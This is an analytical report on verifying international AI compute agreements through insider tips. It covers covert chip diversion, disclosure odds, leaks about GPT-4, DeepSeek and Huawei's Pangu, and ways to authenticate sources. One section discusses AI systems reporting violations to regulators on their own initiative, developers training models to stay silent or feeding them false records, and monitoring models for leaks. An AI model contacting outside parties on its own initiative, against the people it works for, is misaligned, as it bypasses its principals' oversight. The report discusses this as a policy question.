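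Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, says in *Introducing Plan A* that the AI Futures Project expects inspectors to trace 98.5% of existing chips, because large data centres are hard to hide and customer records would lead to most of the other chips. He adds that the project estimates China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage by secretly using the remaining 1.5% to develop a military AI.

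The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80% confidence, that a competent Chinese effort beginning a year before the agreement could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States obtaining unambiguous evidence of a violation. Alexander's 1.5% is slightly above the pessimistic end of that range. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently, and it covers the diversion of the chips, not the chance that someone later discovers the project using them. One insider's report would probably not count as unambiguous evidence, so the United States might receive several true tips about a diversion that the estimate still counts as successful.

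One version of the scenario follows a Chinese covert project with computing capacity equivalent to about 500,000 H100 chips, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. Its progress is slow because its share is so small. But 500,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than 150 times the EU threshold. The team thinks that other states would very likely detect a project of this size even with existing methods. It is more confident about 2040, when states in the scenario can establish that no covert project exists by using better lie detectors and technology that checks what chips are doing without revealing trade secrets.

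*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to enforce AI agreements, is more cautious about hidden chips. It finds that public information can link 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the companies that own them. Much of the rest can probably be traced too, but on the order of a million chips, or about 5%, would still be unaccounted for. The review uses this figure as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. It considers a site equivalent to 100,000 H100s difficult but not impossible to hide, and recommends whistleblower programmes to supplement other detection methods.

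Insiders should be more useful for detecting a project of this kind than for detecting a single training run. If 287 people know about it and p is 0.1%, the chance of at least one disclosure over ten years is about 94%, assuming they act independently. Loyalty is also harder to maintain for a decade than for three months, since people fall out with their managers, retire or change their minds, and each replacement adds to the number who know. But a small group of committed officials and engineers might keep the secret, and the model cannot measure how likely that is.

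### When AI systems do the work

Developers may soon need fewer insiders. If AI systems took over most of the engineering and the number of insiders fell from 287 to 30, the chance of a disclosure within a year would fall from 94% to 26% if each insider had a 1% chance of disclosing that year, and from 25% to 3% if each had a 0.1% chance. A developer could also choose the remaining 30 more carefully. Most of them would be senior, but seniority doesn't guarantee silence. At least a third of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied were executives, and between 20% and 33% had been complicit in the wrongdoing they reported.

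Each remaining source would be more valuable, but perhaps easier to catch. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make human sources more important to intelligence services. It predicts that AI will make technical surveillance cheap, flood the world with disinformation, and possibly make electronic communications less secure. But it also says that counterintelligence services might use AI to predict where intelligence officers will operate. An employer could use similar tools to look for staff who seem likely to talk.

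Some researchers have suggested that AI systems could report violations themselves. A system that writes training code and schedules jobs would see much of what engineers and cluster managers see now, and it would have no career to lose. It could also report within minutes, in time to stop a 90-day run.

Copies of an AI model are even less independent of one another than human insiders are. Ten thousand copies have had the same training, so they will tend to react to the same evidence in the same way. In the disclosure model they count as little more than one insider. If the developer has trained the model never to contact outsiders, every copy will stay silent, and adding more copies does not help. Honest developers also have good reasons to train their models this way. Security specialists already warn that AI models could leak secrets as employees can, and they recommend monitoring the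 models for leaks. A report that a model sent to a regulator on its own initiative would look like any other leak to those monitors.

An AI system could also mistake a test for a real training run or misread a log, and a thousand copies might then send the same false report. A verifier could not treat those reports as corroborating each other. A developer could deceive the system by giving it false records or splitting a large run into jobs that each look harmless.

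It might work better if the developer and the verifier agreed in advance on what the system could report. For example, it could be allowed to read the job records and send the verifier only a statement of whether total compute matched the declaration. Such a system would be more like a monitoring device than a whistleblower. It would require the developer's consent, and the verifier would need a way to confirm that the developer had not altered it. It also could not detect compute used on clusters it was not connected to.

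## How reliable insider claims about AI compute have been

A verifier has to decide how much to trust a tip about compute. The tip can be wrong in several ways, most of which can happen without anyone lying.

### How claims go wrong

A source can count every chip correctly and still get the total compute wrong, because Nvidia quotes several peak rates for the same chip. ZDNET's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unveils next-gen 'Blackwell' chip family at GTC* gives the H100's peak rate as about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That is twice the usual figure for training, because it applies to less precise numbers, which the chip processes faster. An engineer who used the wrong rate would unknowingly double the estimate of a run's compute.

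Someone who hears "50,000 chips" from a colleague may repeat the number accurately without knowing whether it referred to chips ordered, installed or assigned to one run. Hearsay therefore makes it easy to confuse the capacity a company owns with the compute it used. It can also make one source look like several, since five people who heard the same rumour will all confirm it.

Some sources exaggerate, perhaps because a bigger project makes their work sound more important or is more likely to interest a journalist. Others have a grudge. A grudge alone is a poor reason to dismiss a source, because at least ten of the 30 successful whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's study had one. But a resentful engineer is probably more reliable about how many chips a project used than about why a manager approved it.

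Planted falsehoods are the hardest problem. A rival might invent a hidden cluster to provoke an inspection, or a company might give each suspected leaker a slightly different number to see which one reaches the press. *Espionage in Our AI Future* says that intelligence sources fabricate reports because they have lost their access, fear that their handlers will drop them, want more money, or secretly work for the other side. It warns that AI makes this easier. A fabricator can give a language model real names, an organisation chart and past reports, and get back plausible stories. Image and video generators can supply supporting evidence. Claims about compute may be especially easy to fake, because a model can also make the chip count, duration and FLOP total agree.

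### What a second source adds

The likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of evidence should change a verifier's mind. It is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a certain kind of engineer would report a hidden run in 20% of cases where one existed and in 2% of cases where none did, such a report has a likelihood ratio of 10.

The calculation is easiest with odds. If a verifier thinks there is a 5% chance that a company has a hidden training run, the odds are 1 to 19. A report with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises them to 10 to 19, or a probability of about 34%. How much a second report should change that estimate depends on where its source got the information.

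| Evidence | Odds | Probability of a hidden run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One source with a ratio of 10 | 10 to 19 | 34% |
| A second source who only repeats the first | 10 to 19 | 34% |
| A second source who knows a little independently (ratio of 2) | 20 to 19 | 51% |
| A second, independent source with a ratio of 10 | 100 to 19 | 84% |

A 34% probability of guilt gives a regulator good reason to ask for records, but the company is still more likely to be innocent. Even a probability of 84% would be weak justification for a large fine.

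The same person can have a different ratio for each part of a claim. A technician's ratio might be well above 10 for the number of chips but close to 1 for what they were computing. The numbers in the table are illustrative, and real ones can only come from checking how past claims turned out.

### The GPT-4 leak

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and kept its design secret. In June, George Hotz, the founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, said that GPT-4 consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each. Hotz did not work for OpenAI. *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (The Decoder, 2023) reports that Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the AI software PyTorch, replied that he "might have heard the same" and that people passed such information around without wanting to say it aloud. His reply may not be independent corroboration, because both men could have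 heard the rumour from the same person.

On 10 July, SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, published a fuller account, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023). Patel and Wong attributed their information only to "many sources". The details were for paying subscribers, but somebody soon posted them on Twitter and Pastebin. Patel and Wong said that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters, most of them in 16 sub-networks, or "experts", of about 111 billion each, and that two experts processed each token. They also said that OpenAI had trained the model on about 13 trillion tokens at a cost of around $63 million. HackerNoon's *The Next Era of AI*, a less reliable source, adds that the run used about 25,000 A100s, the generation of Nvidia chip before the H100, for 90 to 100 days.

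These figures allow a check, because they cover both ways of estimating compute. Only the parameters that process each token count, so the model gives

6 × 222 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

An A100 has a peak rate of about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so 25,000 of them running at that rate for 90 to 100 days would perform between 6.1 × 10²⁵ and 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The two estimates agree if utilisation was about 26–29%, which is low but believable.

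The leaked numbers are consistent with each other, which they probably wouldn't be if they came from a garbled rumour. But a competent fabricator could have chosen consistent numbers, and an honest analyst could have calculated some of them from the others. The $63 million figure looks as if it was calculated this way, since it works out to little more than a dollar per chip-hour.

Hotz and SemiAnalysis gave similar total parameter counts but different numbers of experts, and the number of experts matters more for compute. If two of Hotz's larger experts had processed each token, the total would be about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the SemiAnalysis figure. Applying the formula for dense models to all 1.8 trillion parameters would give 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about eight times the SemiAnalysis figure, even though the parameter count was accurate.

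The best later evidence came from Nvidia. In March 2024 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the company's GTC conference that training a model with trillions of parameters would take "30 billion quadrillion" operations, or 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Analytics Vidhya's *Insights from NVIDIA’s GTC Conference 2024* reported that he said GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters. Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) gave a more careful account, noting that Nvidia had called the model "GPT-MoE" and that many people believed it was GPT-4.

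Nvidia made the chips, so Huang may well have known. But the leak had been public for eight months by then, and Nvidia could have taken the number from it. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* says GPT-4 likely used around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but this corroborates the leak only if Epoch reached its estimate without using the leaked figures.

The leak was probably right to within about a factor of two, but OpenAI made no statement at the time and no independent measurement has confirmed or refuted it. The leak revealed compute that OpenAI had not published, but this was not a violation, since neither the EU nor the Californian threshold existed in 2023.

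### DeepSeek's 50,000 chips

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek surprised investors with R1, a model that rivalled some of OpenAI's. TechSpot reported that DeepSeek had trained R1 on 2,048 H800 chips for $5.576 million. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower connections between chips to comply with US export controls. The reported chip count and cost were for V3, the earlier model on which DeepSeek built R1. V3's developers had warned that the cost covered only V3's official training and left out earlier research and experiments, in a passage quoted by Heise's *DeepSeek*.

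Alexandr Wang, then the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and couldn't discuss them because having them violated US export controls. Wang was not a DeepSeek insider, and his company sold data to DeepSeek's American competitors. Sherwood News' *The trillion dollar mystery surrounding DeepSeek's Nvidia GPUs* called most suspicions of this kind speculation.

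SemiAnalysis published the most detailed account on 31 January. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, and stressed that this was "not the same as 50,000 H100". The Hopper generation includes the H100, the H800 and the much slower H20, which Nvidia could still sell to China. According to Heise's summary, SemiAnalysis counted 10,000 H100s from the grey market, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, plus 10,000 older A100s. Heise suggests that Wang may have confused Hopper chips with H100s.

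An H20 has roughly 15% of an H100's peak rate, so SemiAnalysis's 50,000 Hopper chips would be equivalent to about 24,500 H100s. Wang's version would overstate DeepSeek's capacity by a factor of two. It would also exaggerate the possible violation, because the H20s were legal and DeepSeek seems to have bought its H800s before the United States banned them in October 2023. Only the 10,000 H100s would clearly raise a question under the export rules.

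News coverage often presented the 50,000 chips as evidence that DeepSeek had lied about the 2,048. But the figures measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 2,048 H800s | Chips used for V3's official training run |
| $5.576 million | Cost of the chip time for that training |
| About 50,000 Hopper chips | Chips available to DeepSeek and its parent company for every purpose |
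| About $1.6 billion | Cost of all their servers |

DeepSeek shared its chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns it. Patel and colleagues say the two companies had the chips in several locations and used them for trading, research and customer traffic as well as training. A company with that many chips could easily train a model on 4% of them.

The compute figures are just as far apart. If chip time cost $2 an hour, $5.576 million would pay for 2,048 chips for about 57 days. Patel and colleagues say the H800 has the same computational power as the H100, so at 40% utilisation the run would come to

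2,048 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 57 days ≈ 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is below the EU threshold of 10²⁵. If DeepSeek had used all 20,000 of its supposed H100s and H800s for the same period, the total would have been about 4 × 10²⁵, well above the threshold. So if the SemiAnalysis figure is true, DeepSeek could have trained a much larger model, but showing that it did would require evidence of a particular training run.

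Patel and colleagues also noticed that the R1 paper gave no compute figure, and argued that DeepSeek had left it out because the figure would reveal more chips than its public statements suggested. They may be right, but nearly all leading developers leave that figure out.

DeepSeek repeated in a later paper, covered by the South China Morning Post, that it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. This adds little evidence because the company was restating its own claim. The total of 50,000 is still an estimate by outside analysts who haven't disclosed their methods. The public evidence neither confirms nor refutes either figure, and both could be true.

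### DeepSeek's Blackwell chips

A more specific accusation followed in late 2025, when The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that DeepSeek was training its next major model on thousands of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Blackwell is the generation after Hopper, and the United States does not allow companies to export it to China. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* says the report cited six people familiar with the matter. In their account, the chips first went legally to data centres in Southeast Asia, where Nvidia or its partners installed and tested them. Dealers then took the servers apart, moved them through customs under false pretences and reassembled them in China. The smugglers preferred servers with eight chips because they are easier to move.

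Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of "phantom data centers" but that it follows up on any report of smuggling. This is weaker than a denial because it covers only what Nvidia had seen.

An unnamed senior US official then made a similar claim in Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (February 2026). The official said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, which were probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not reply.

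Reuters described this as confirmation by the US government. Readers could not tell how much the claim added to The Information's report, because they did not know the official's source. The claim was strong corroboration if American intelligence agencies had seen the Inner Mongolia site for themselves, but it added little if they had spoken to the same smugglers as The Information or had only read its report.

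The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove the technical signs that it had used American chips and, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*, that it would publicly credit chips made by the Chinese company Huawei. These predictions were easier to test, and neither holds up well. DeepSeek released the model, V4, in April. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, a survey of the 4,000 most downloaded models as of early May 2026, found that DeepSeek's documentation did not say it had trained any of its models on Huawei chips, although news reports often said that it had.

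#### Evidence in the model itself

In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, which analyzes open-weight models as a way to test part of the claim without insiders. Before training starts, software fills a model with random-looking numbers. PyTorch divides this job among the chip's processing units, so the number of units affects where each number ends up.

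Kasanmascheff gives a simplified example in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. If 48 workers share the job of filling in a model's starting values, the first worker fills positions 1, 49 and 97. If 40 share it, the same values go to positions 1, 41 and 81. Training changes most starting values, but it can leave a few untouched, such as those reserved for symbols that never appear in the training data. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of starting conditions and chip layouts for ones that reproduced the untouched values.

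The clearest match was DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When DePue ran the software on a real Blackwell B300, it exactly reproduced 445 of the 469 rows of numbers he had selected. A Hopper H100 reproduced the surviving values in the older V3, and neither chip could reproduce the values in the other model. Barik reports in *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI* that the method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. DePue found Blackwell patterns in six recent models from four Chinese companies, including the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. He ruled out specially configured AMD chips for V4-Flash but could not completely rule them out for the other five.

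This evidence is independent of the insiders and strongly corroborates one part of their account. The rest has much less support.

| Part of the claim | Public evidence by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek had access to Blackwell chips | Strong, from the starting values in V4-Flash |
| DeepSeek trained V4 on them | Likely, but the starting values show only which chip created them |
| The chips were in China | Unnamed sources and one unnamed official |
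| DeepSeek broke export law | Depends on where the chips were and how it got them |

The last two rows matter most to anyone enforcing export controls. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) quotes DePue as saying that his findings do not show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the rules. It adds that Chinese companies could apparently still rent Blackwells abroad legally. Some seem to have done so on a large scale. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* mentions a Wall Street Journal report of 36,000 Blackwells in Malaysia for use by ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

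V4-Pro matches the GB200 or GB300, which Nvidia usually sells in racks of 72 chips. This fits renting better than smuggling, because The Information's sources described smugglers who relied on eight-chip servers. But V4-Flash matches the kind of Blackwell that comes in eight-chip servers, and DeepSeek could have obtained chips by both routes.

DePue's method gives little information about the amount of compute. Barik reports an estimate of about 12,000 Blackwells (range 7,000 to 22,000) for five training runs by several companies. The estimate depends on assumptions about how long the runs lasted and how efficiently the chips worked, and The Vanguard notes that DePue is not confident in these estimates. The insiders' claim of "thousands" of chips is compatible with them but too vague to be much of a test.

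The US government has since made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. On 16 November, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, the Commerce Department announced a rule that requires suppliers to get a licence if they know that a foreign data centre will provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. The rule does not show whether DeepSeek rented or smuggled its chips. On 17 November, 15 national security and AI policy experts asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers after learning that they were diverting chips to China. Their request is not evidence that Nvidia knew. *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026) reported that Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

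The insiders described DeepSeek's use of Blackwells months before the company released V4 and nearly a year before DePue's analysis. A regulator would have been right to open an investigation based on their account, but if it had fined someone for smuggling on that basis, it would still have no public proof to support the fine.

### The Pangu account

The fourth case concerns a company accused of using less training compute than it implied. In July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI compared the parameters of Pangu Pro MoE, a model Huawei had recently made available to download, with those of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B and found a correlation of 0.927. Similar comparisons usually give no more than 0.7, according to The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16* (2025). HonestAGI concluded that Huawei had not trained Pangu Pro MoE independently.

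Huawei denied copying Qwen. It acknowledged that its developers had referred to open-source software, which it described as common practice.

An anonymous author who claimed to work at Huawei published a long account on GitHub. The author alleged that Huawei's Small Model Lab had repeatedly taken other developers' trained models and presented them as its own. The lab had supposedly started with Qwen and later used DeepSeek-V3 to produce a model with 718 billion parameters. The author said a different team had struggled to train models from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips but had eventually succeeded.

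If the allegation is true, Huawei's own training compute for the copied models was far smaller than their size would imply. A verifier who estimated it as 6 × parameters × tokens would include compute that Alibaba or DeepSeek had used. Insiders can therefore correct an estimate downwards as well as upwards, which matters if a company wants to exaggerate what its chips can do.

The technical evidence is weaker than DePue's. USC INK Lab explains in its teaching material on model fingerprints that the direction of a model's weights doesn't change much during further training, so comparing parameters can reveal a shared origin. But a correlation is harder to interpret than an exact match. The 0.927 correlation is convincing only if independently trained models of similar design almost never score that high, so its strength as evidence depends on which models HonestAGI used for comparison. DePue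 could test his method against 24 models with known hardware and run it on physical chips. A single high correlation is a good reason to look further, and other researchers could do that because the parameters are public.

The insider's account doesn't settle the question either. It appeared after HonestAGI's analysis, so the author could have built the Qwen part of the story around a result that was already public. The author also knew only from colleagues' accounts that the team had deliberately trained on bad data to remove traces of Qwen.

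The author also seems to have had a grievance. He or she complains of a double standard in which the team that cut corners had more freedom, while the team that trained from scratch struggled to get computing resources. This grievance could have motivated an honest disclosure or an exaggerated one.

The claim about DeepSeek-V3 is more useful. The author could not have copied it from HonestAGI's published comparison, which did not cover it, and anyone with access to the 718-billion-parameter model's weights could test it. A test that supported the claim would raise confidence in the rest of the account. Until then, the copying allegation remains plausible but unproven.

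### Which claims have held up

Insiders and people with insider contacts have been most reliable on concrete technical facts. Strong physical evidence now supports the sources who said that DeepSeek had Blackwell chips, and the leaked size of GPT-4 has held up reasonably well. Estimates of a company's total chip stock have been harder to confirm. Claims about where chips were, who broke the law and why have the least support, although regulators often need this information most.

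Most of the claims that people could test were also about open models. DePue's method requires a model's parameters, so outsiders could not have used it to test a claim about GPT-4 in 2023 and cannot use it to test one about GPT-6 Astra now. As with the GPT-4 leak, an insider's account of a hidden run at OpenAI or Anthropic would probably give outsiders internally consistent numbers that they could not check unless the company or a regulator opened its records.

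None of the four cases involved an insider who spoke under their own name, and none concerned a false declaration to a regulator. They became public because someone found them credible or interesting enough to publish, so they may not resemble the tips a regulator would receive. Even if all four claims had proved entirely correct, they would show very little, because a type of source that was right only 47% of the time would be right four times in a row about 5% of the time.

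## Confirming that a source and their documents are genuine

An anonymous writer who claimed to work at Huawei published the Pangu account, but readers had no way to check even the writer's employment. A verifier who receives a similar tip about hidden compute has to confirm that the source holds the job they describe and that any documents are authentic, preferably without exposing the source to their employer. The claim can still be wrong if both checks pass, because a cluster manager can misread authentic job logs.

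A hoax in January 2026 showed how easily a stranger can now fake a job and supporting documents. A Reddit user who claimed to be a developer at a food delivery company accused it of using a "desperation score" to manipulate drivers' pay. The post received over 87,000 upvotes, according to PR Daily's *A Reddit hoax went viral then DoorDash and Uber Eats fired back*. Casey Newton, the founder of the technology newsletter Platformer, contacted the user to verify the story and received an Uber Eats employee badge and an 18-page "internal" document. Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* reports that both were AI-generated.

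### Questions and employment records

The easiest test is to ask questions that only someone in the job could answer. A cluster manager should know how the scheduling software names its queues and what failed during the last big outage. The verifier needs someone who can check the answers, such as a former employee. If 90% of real managers and 5% of impostors would pass, a pass multiplies the odds that the source is real by 18. Five more questions of the same kind may add little, because an impostor with a stolen staff handbook could answer them all. A planted source can also learn from the questions what the verifier already knows.

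Follow-up questions work only if the source comes back to read them. SpeakUp, which sells reporting systems to employers, found that 45.8% of people who filed a report logged back in to read the reply, according to Allwork.Space's *Corporate Whistleblowers Don't Report And Walk Away* (2026). That figure comes from a press release and concerns reports to employers. If the rate is similar for regulators, a verifier who saves important questions for a second message would lose about half of the sources.

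A payslip or contract is more direct evidence of a job, but it names the source, and the obvious way to check it is to call the employer, which could expose them. Beri and Baker recommend letting AI whistleblowers submit anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform. A lawyer could inspect the payslip and tell the verifier only that the client manages a cluster, though the verifier would then depend on the lawyer to spot a forgery. Anonymity also may not last. Four whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample sought it, and two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, later lost it.

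### Documents and forgeries

Most files contain metadata, such as the author's username, the creation date and the software used. Anyone can edit metadata, so plausible metadata is weak evidence that a file is genuine. It is more useful for detecting careless forgeries, such as a log supposedly exported in March that has a creation date in June. Metadata can also identify the source to anyone who receives the file, so a verifier should keep the original private and never show it to the company.

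Bloomberg used a better test in 2026, after it obtained 73 documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm under Western sanctions for spreading disinformation. Most had no company logo. According to a Ukrainian account of the investigation, Головне в Україні's *Bloomberg*, European officials and researchers considered the documents genuine because of their content and style, which partly resembled documents made public in 2024. A forger could have copied that style from the earlier documents. But Bloomberg also checked historical records from the domain name system, the internet's directory of site addresses, and confirmed that 42 websites shown in the leaked screenshots had existed. Almost all had used the same Russian IP address, which the documents also mentioned. This match would be much harder to fake, because a forger would have had to find the sites or set them up in advance.

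These checks matter more now that AI can produce convincing documents. An 18-page internal report used to take a lot of work to forge, so its length and detail were some evidence that it was real, but now they are very little evidence. In GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, investigative editor Sandrine Rigaud makes a similar point about supposedly hacked material and says journalists need to do more traditional reporting to verify it.

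AI detectors can help verify images. In November 2026, Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) examined an image of a supposed US Homeland Security Investigations memo about Apple devices. Four detectors rated it very likely AI-generated, and one of them, SynthID, labeled it "made or edited with OpenAI". That label doesn't prove forgery, because a real document might get it too if the source used an AI tool to remove their name. Detectors are probably less useful for job logs, which are repetitive plain text that a forger can produce with an ordinary script.

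### What an email signature proves

AI hasn't made cryptographic signatures any easier to forge. Many organisations' mail servers use a private key to sign each outgoing email under a standard called DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail). Anyone can check the signature against a public key that the organisation publishes in the domain name system. Changing the signed text invalidates the signature. If an engineer hands over an email in which a manager tells staff to leave a training run out of a declaration, the verifier can confirm, without asking the company, that its server sent that text.

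A DKIM signature proves only that an email passed through the organisation's server, as Trapp points out in *Selfhood in the Shadows*. It doesn't show who handed over the email, because anyone who received it could claim to have written it. It also doesn't show that the contents are true, since an employee could send a made-up job log from a real work account. To check the signature, the verifier needs the original message, not a screenshot, and the original usually contains the recipient's address. Emails that never leave the company's own system may have no DKIM signature at all.

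### Signing as one of a group

*How to Leak a Secret* (Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, 2001) proposes a way for a source to prove that they belong to a group without revealing which member they are. In its example, a cabinet minister wants to leak a story about the prime minister. An ordinary digital signature would identify the minister, while an anonymous message would give a journalist no reason to believe that it came from the cabinet. A "ring signature" would show that one of a listed group of ministers signed the message, but not which one.

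Each member must already have a public key, which anyone can use to scramble a number, and a private key, which only its owner has and which reverses the scrambling. Suppose that A, B and C are cluster managers and B wants to report a hidden run. B takes these steps:

1. B runs the message through a standard formula that produces a short code, *k*. Any change to the message would change *k*.
2. B picks a random starting number, *v*.
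3. B picks random numbers *x*<sub>A</sub> and *x*<sub>C</sub> for the two colleagues and scrambles each with that colleague's public key, which gives *y*<sub>A</sub> and *y*<sub>C</sub>.
4. B calculates the one value of *y*<sub>B</sub> that makes a chain of calculations beginning with *v* also end at *v*: E(*y*<sub>C</sub> ⊕ E(*y*<sub>B</sub> ⊕ E(*y*<sub>A</sub> ⊕ *v*))) = *v*. Here E means encryption with *k* as the key, and ⊕ combines two numbers bit by bit.
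5. B unscrambles *y*<sub>B</sub> with B's own private key to get *x*<sub>B</sub>.

B then sends the message with the three public keys, *v* and the three *x* values. The verifier scrambles each *x* with the matching public key and checks that the chain returns to *v*. An outsider could not make the chain return to *v*, because that requires reversing at least one of the scramblings. All three *x* values look equally random, so the signature doesn't show which one B had to calculate. Someone who has only the signature can identify the signer in a group of *r* people with a probability of at most 1/*r*, however much computing power they have.

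A and C don't have to agree to this or even know about it. B could list hundreds of colleagues, because each one adds only a multiplication or two and a single encryption.

The signature proves that a member signed, but the member may be lying or mistaken. An employer that keeps copies of its staff's private keys could sign a false story itself to discredit the verifier. Everyone in the group must also have a key, and the verifier must know that each key belongs to the person listed. Many software engineers have keys for signing code or logging in to servers, but most data-centre technicians and accountants probably don't.

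The original ring signature scheme also can't show how many sources there are. Nobody can tell whether two signatures came from the same person, so one engineer could pose as two. Cryptographers have since designed "linkable" versions that reveal when a member signs twice.

### Proving a work address without giving a name

Easier tools verify employees through their work email addresses. In 2025 Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab built several with Psst, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in technology companies and government. One tool generates a random grocery list, which the employee sends from a work account to a personal one. The employee uploads the received email, and the tool checks its DKIM signature and the list. Nobody else could have sent that list from that address, which closes the gap Trapp describes. The employee then receives a digital credential that proves control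 of an address at the company.

Another tool, a browser extension, proves that LinkedIn has verified someone's work email without revealing their name or full address. Former employees can also use it if they verified the address before they left. A third tool checks whether a person is connected to the company's network and disguises the check as a visit to an ordinary website. It doesn't work well for small companies, which often lack recognisable network addresses. Being connected also doesn't prove that someone works there, because visitors may use a company's network too. Applied Social Media Lab's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* offers the grocery-list tool as a live demonstration and describes the network check as a prototype.

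These tools prove that someone has a connection to a company, but not what job they do. A receptionist would get the same credential as a cluster manager, so a verifier would still need to ask knowledge questions. The network check also conflicts with the advice on Psst's own website, which tells people to leave if they are using a work device or network because their employer may have logged the visit. The disguise could hide the check from the company's network, but not from monitoring software on the employee's laptop. Trapp says that Psst's fieldwork found a relatively low risk of outsiders posing as insiders at large technology companies. That may not hold for claims about secret compute, which rival companies and states have reasons to fabricate.

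Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, already does a simpler version of this. Antena 3's *Aplicația unde angajații din tech află că vor fi concediați* reports that Blind has more than 3.5 million registered users in North America. Users verify a work email address, but other users never see their names. A Blind post about a hidden cluster would therefore be better evidence than a post from a new Reddit account, if Blind checks the addresses properly.

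### Holding a report until someone else makes one

An insider who can prove their employment may still fear being the only person to speak. In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) proposed that people give their allegations to a trusted intermediary, who keeps them sealed until someone else makes an allegation against the same party. They focused mainly on sexual harassment but suggested corporate whistleblowing as another use. Depositors don't know whether anyone has filed a report before them, which makes it harder to copy an earlier accusation.

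The drawback is that some reports are never matched. Suppose again that 287 insiders know about a hidden run and each decides independently whether to report it. If they all used the escrow but it made them no more willing to report, a verifier would be much less likely to hear anything.

| Chance that each insider reports in a year | Period | If one report is enough | If the escrow needs two |
|---|---|---|---|
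| 0.1% | One year | 25% | 3% |
| 1% | One year | 94% | 78% |
| 1% | 90 days | 51% | 16% |

In the first row, the escrow would have to make each person more than three times as willing to report just to bring the chance back to 25%. That is possible if people stay quiet mainly because they fear going first. Ayres and Unkovic think escrows are most useful where people underreport and more than one person is likely to know of the wrongdoing. They would also let anyone who has deposited a report go directly to the authorities instead of waiting.

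Psst offers a service of this kind. According to CJR (2025), it began taking submissions in January 2025 and received roughly 100 requests for support in its first year, 55 of them through a test version of its encrypted "safe". Its co-founder Jennifer Gibson told GIJN that the matching system had found at least one employee who shared a colleague's concerns, but that most people wanted to speak to a lawyer straight away. There is little evidence so far about how well escrow works for technology companies.

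Psst's staff still matched reports by hand in August 2025, according to *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025). The Harvard lab has built a prototype that would remove the need to trust the staff. It encrypts each report on the sender's device and splits it into fragments stored on independent servers, which release the fragments only when enough reports have the same company and issue tags. But the tags are broad. If two reports about the same company are tagged "AI safety", one might concern a hidden training run and the other a skipped safety test, so somebody still has to read both to see whether they support each other.

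Two reports about the same run are independent only if the people who made them haven't conferred. Ayres and Unkovic say that matching reports are protected from copying only "absent collusion", and honest colleagues can cause the same problem by discussing the run before each files a report. A verifier should ask each person how they learned each fact. If both make the same unusual mistake about the number of chips, they probably got the number from the same place.

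### How much detail gives a source away

The details that make a claim easiest to check are often the ones that identify the source. Suppose 287 people worked on a project, 40 knew roughly how many chips a run used, and six saw the log with its exact start time. A source who reports "tens of thousands of chips" could be any of the 40, but one who quotes the start time must be one of the six or have spoken to one of them. This is true even if the source uses a ring signature that lists all 287 as possible signers.

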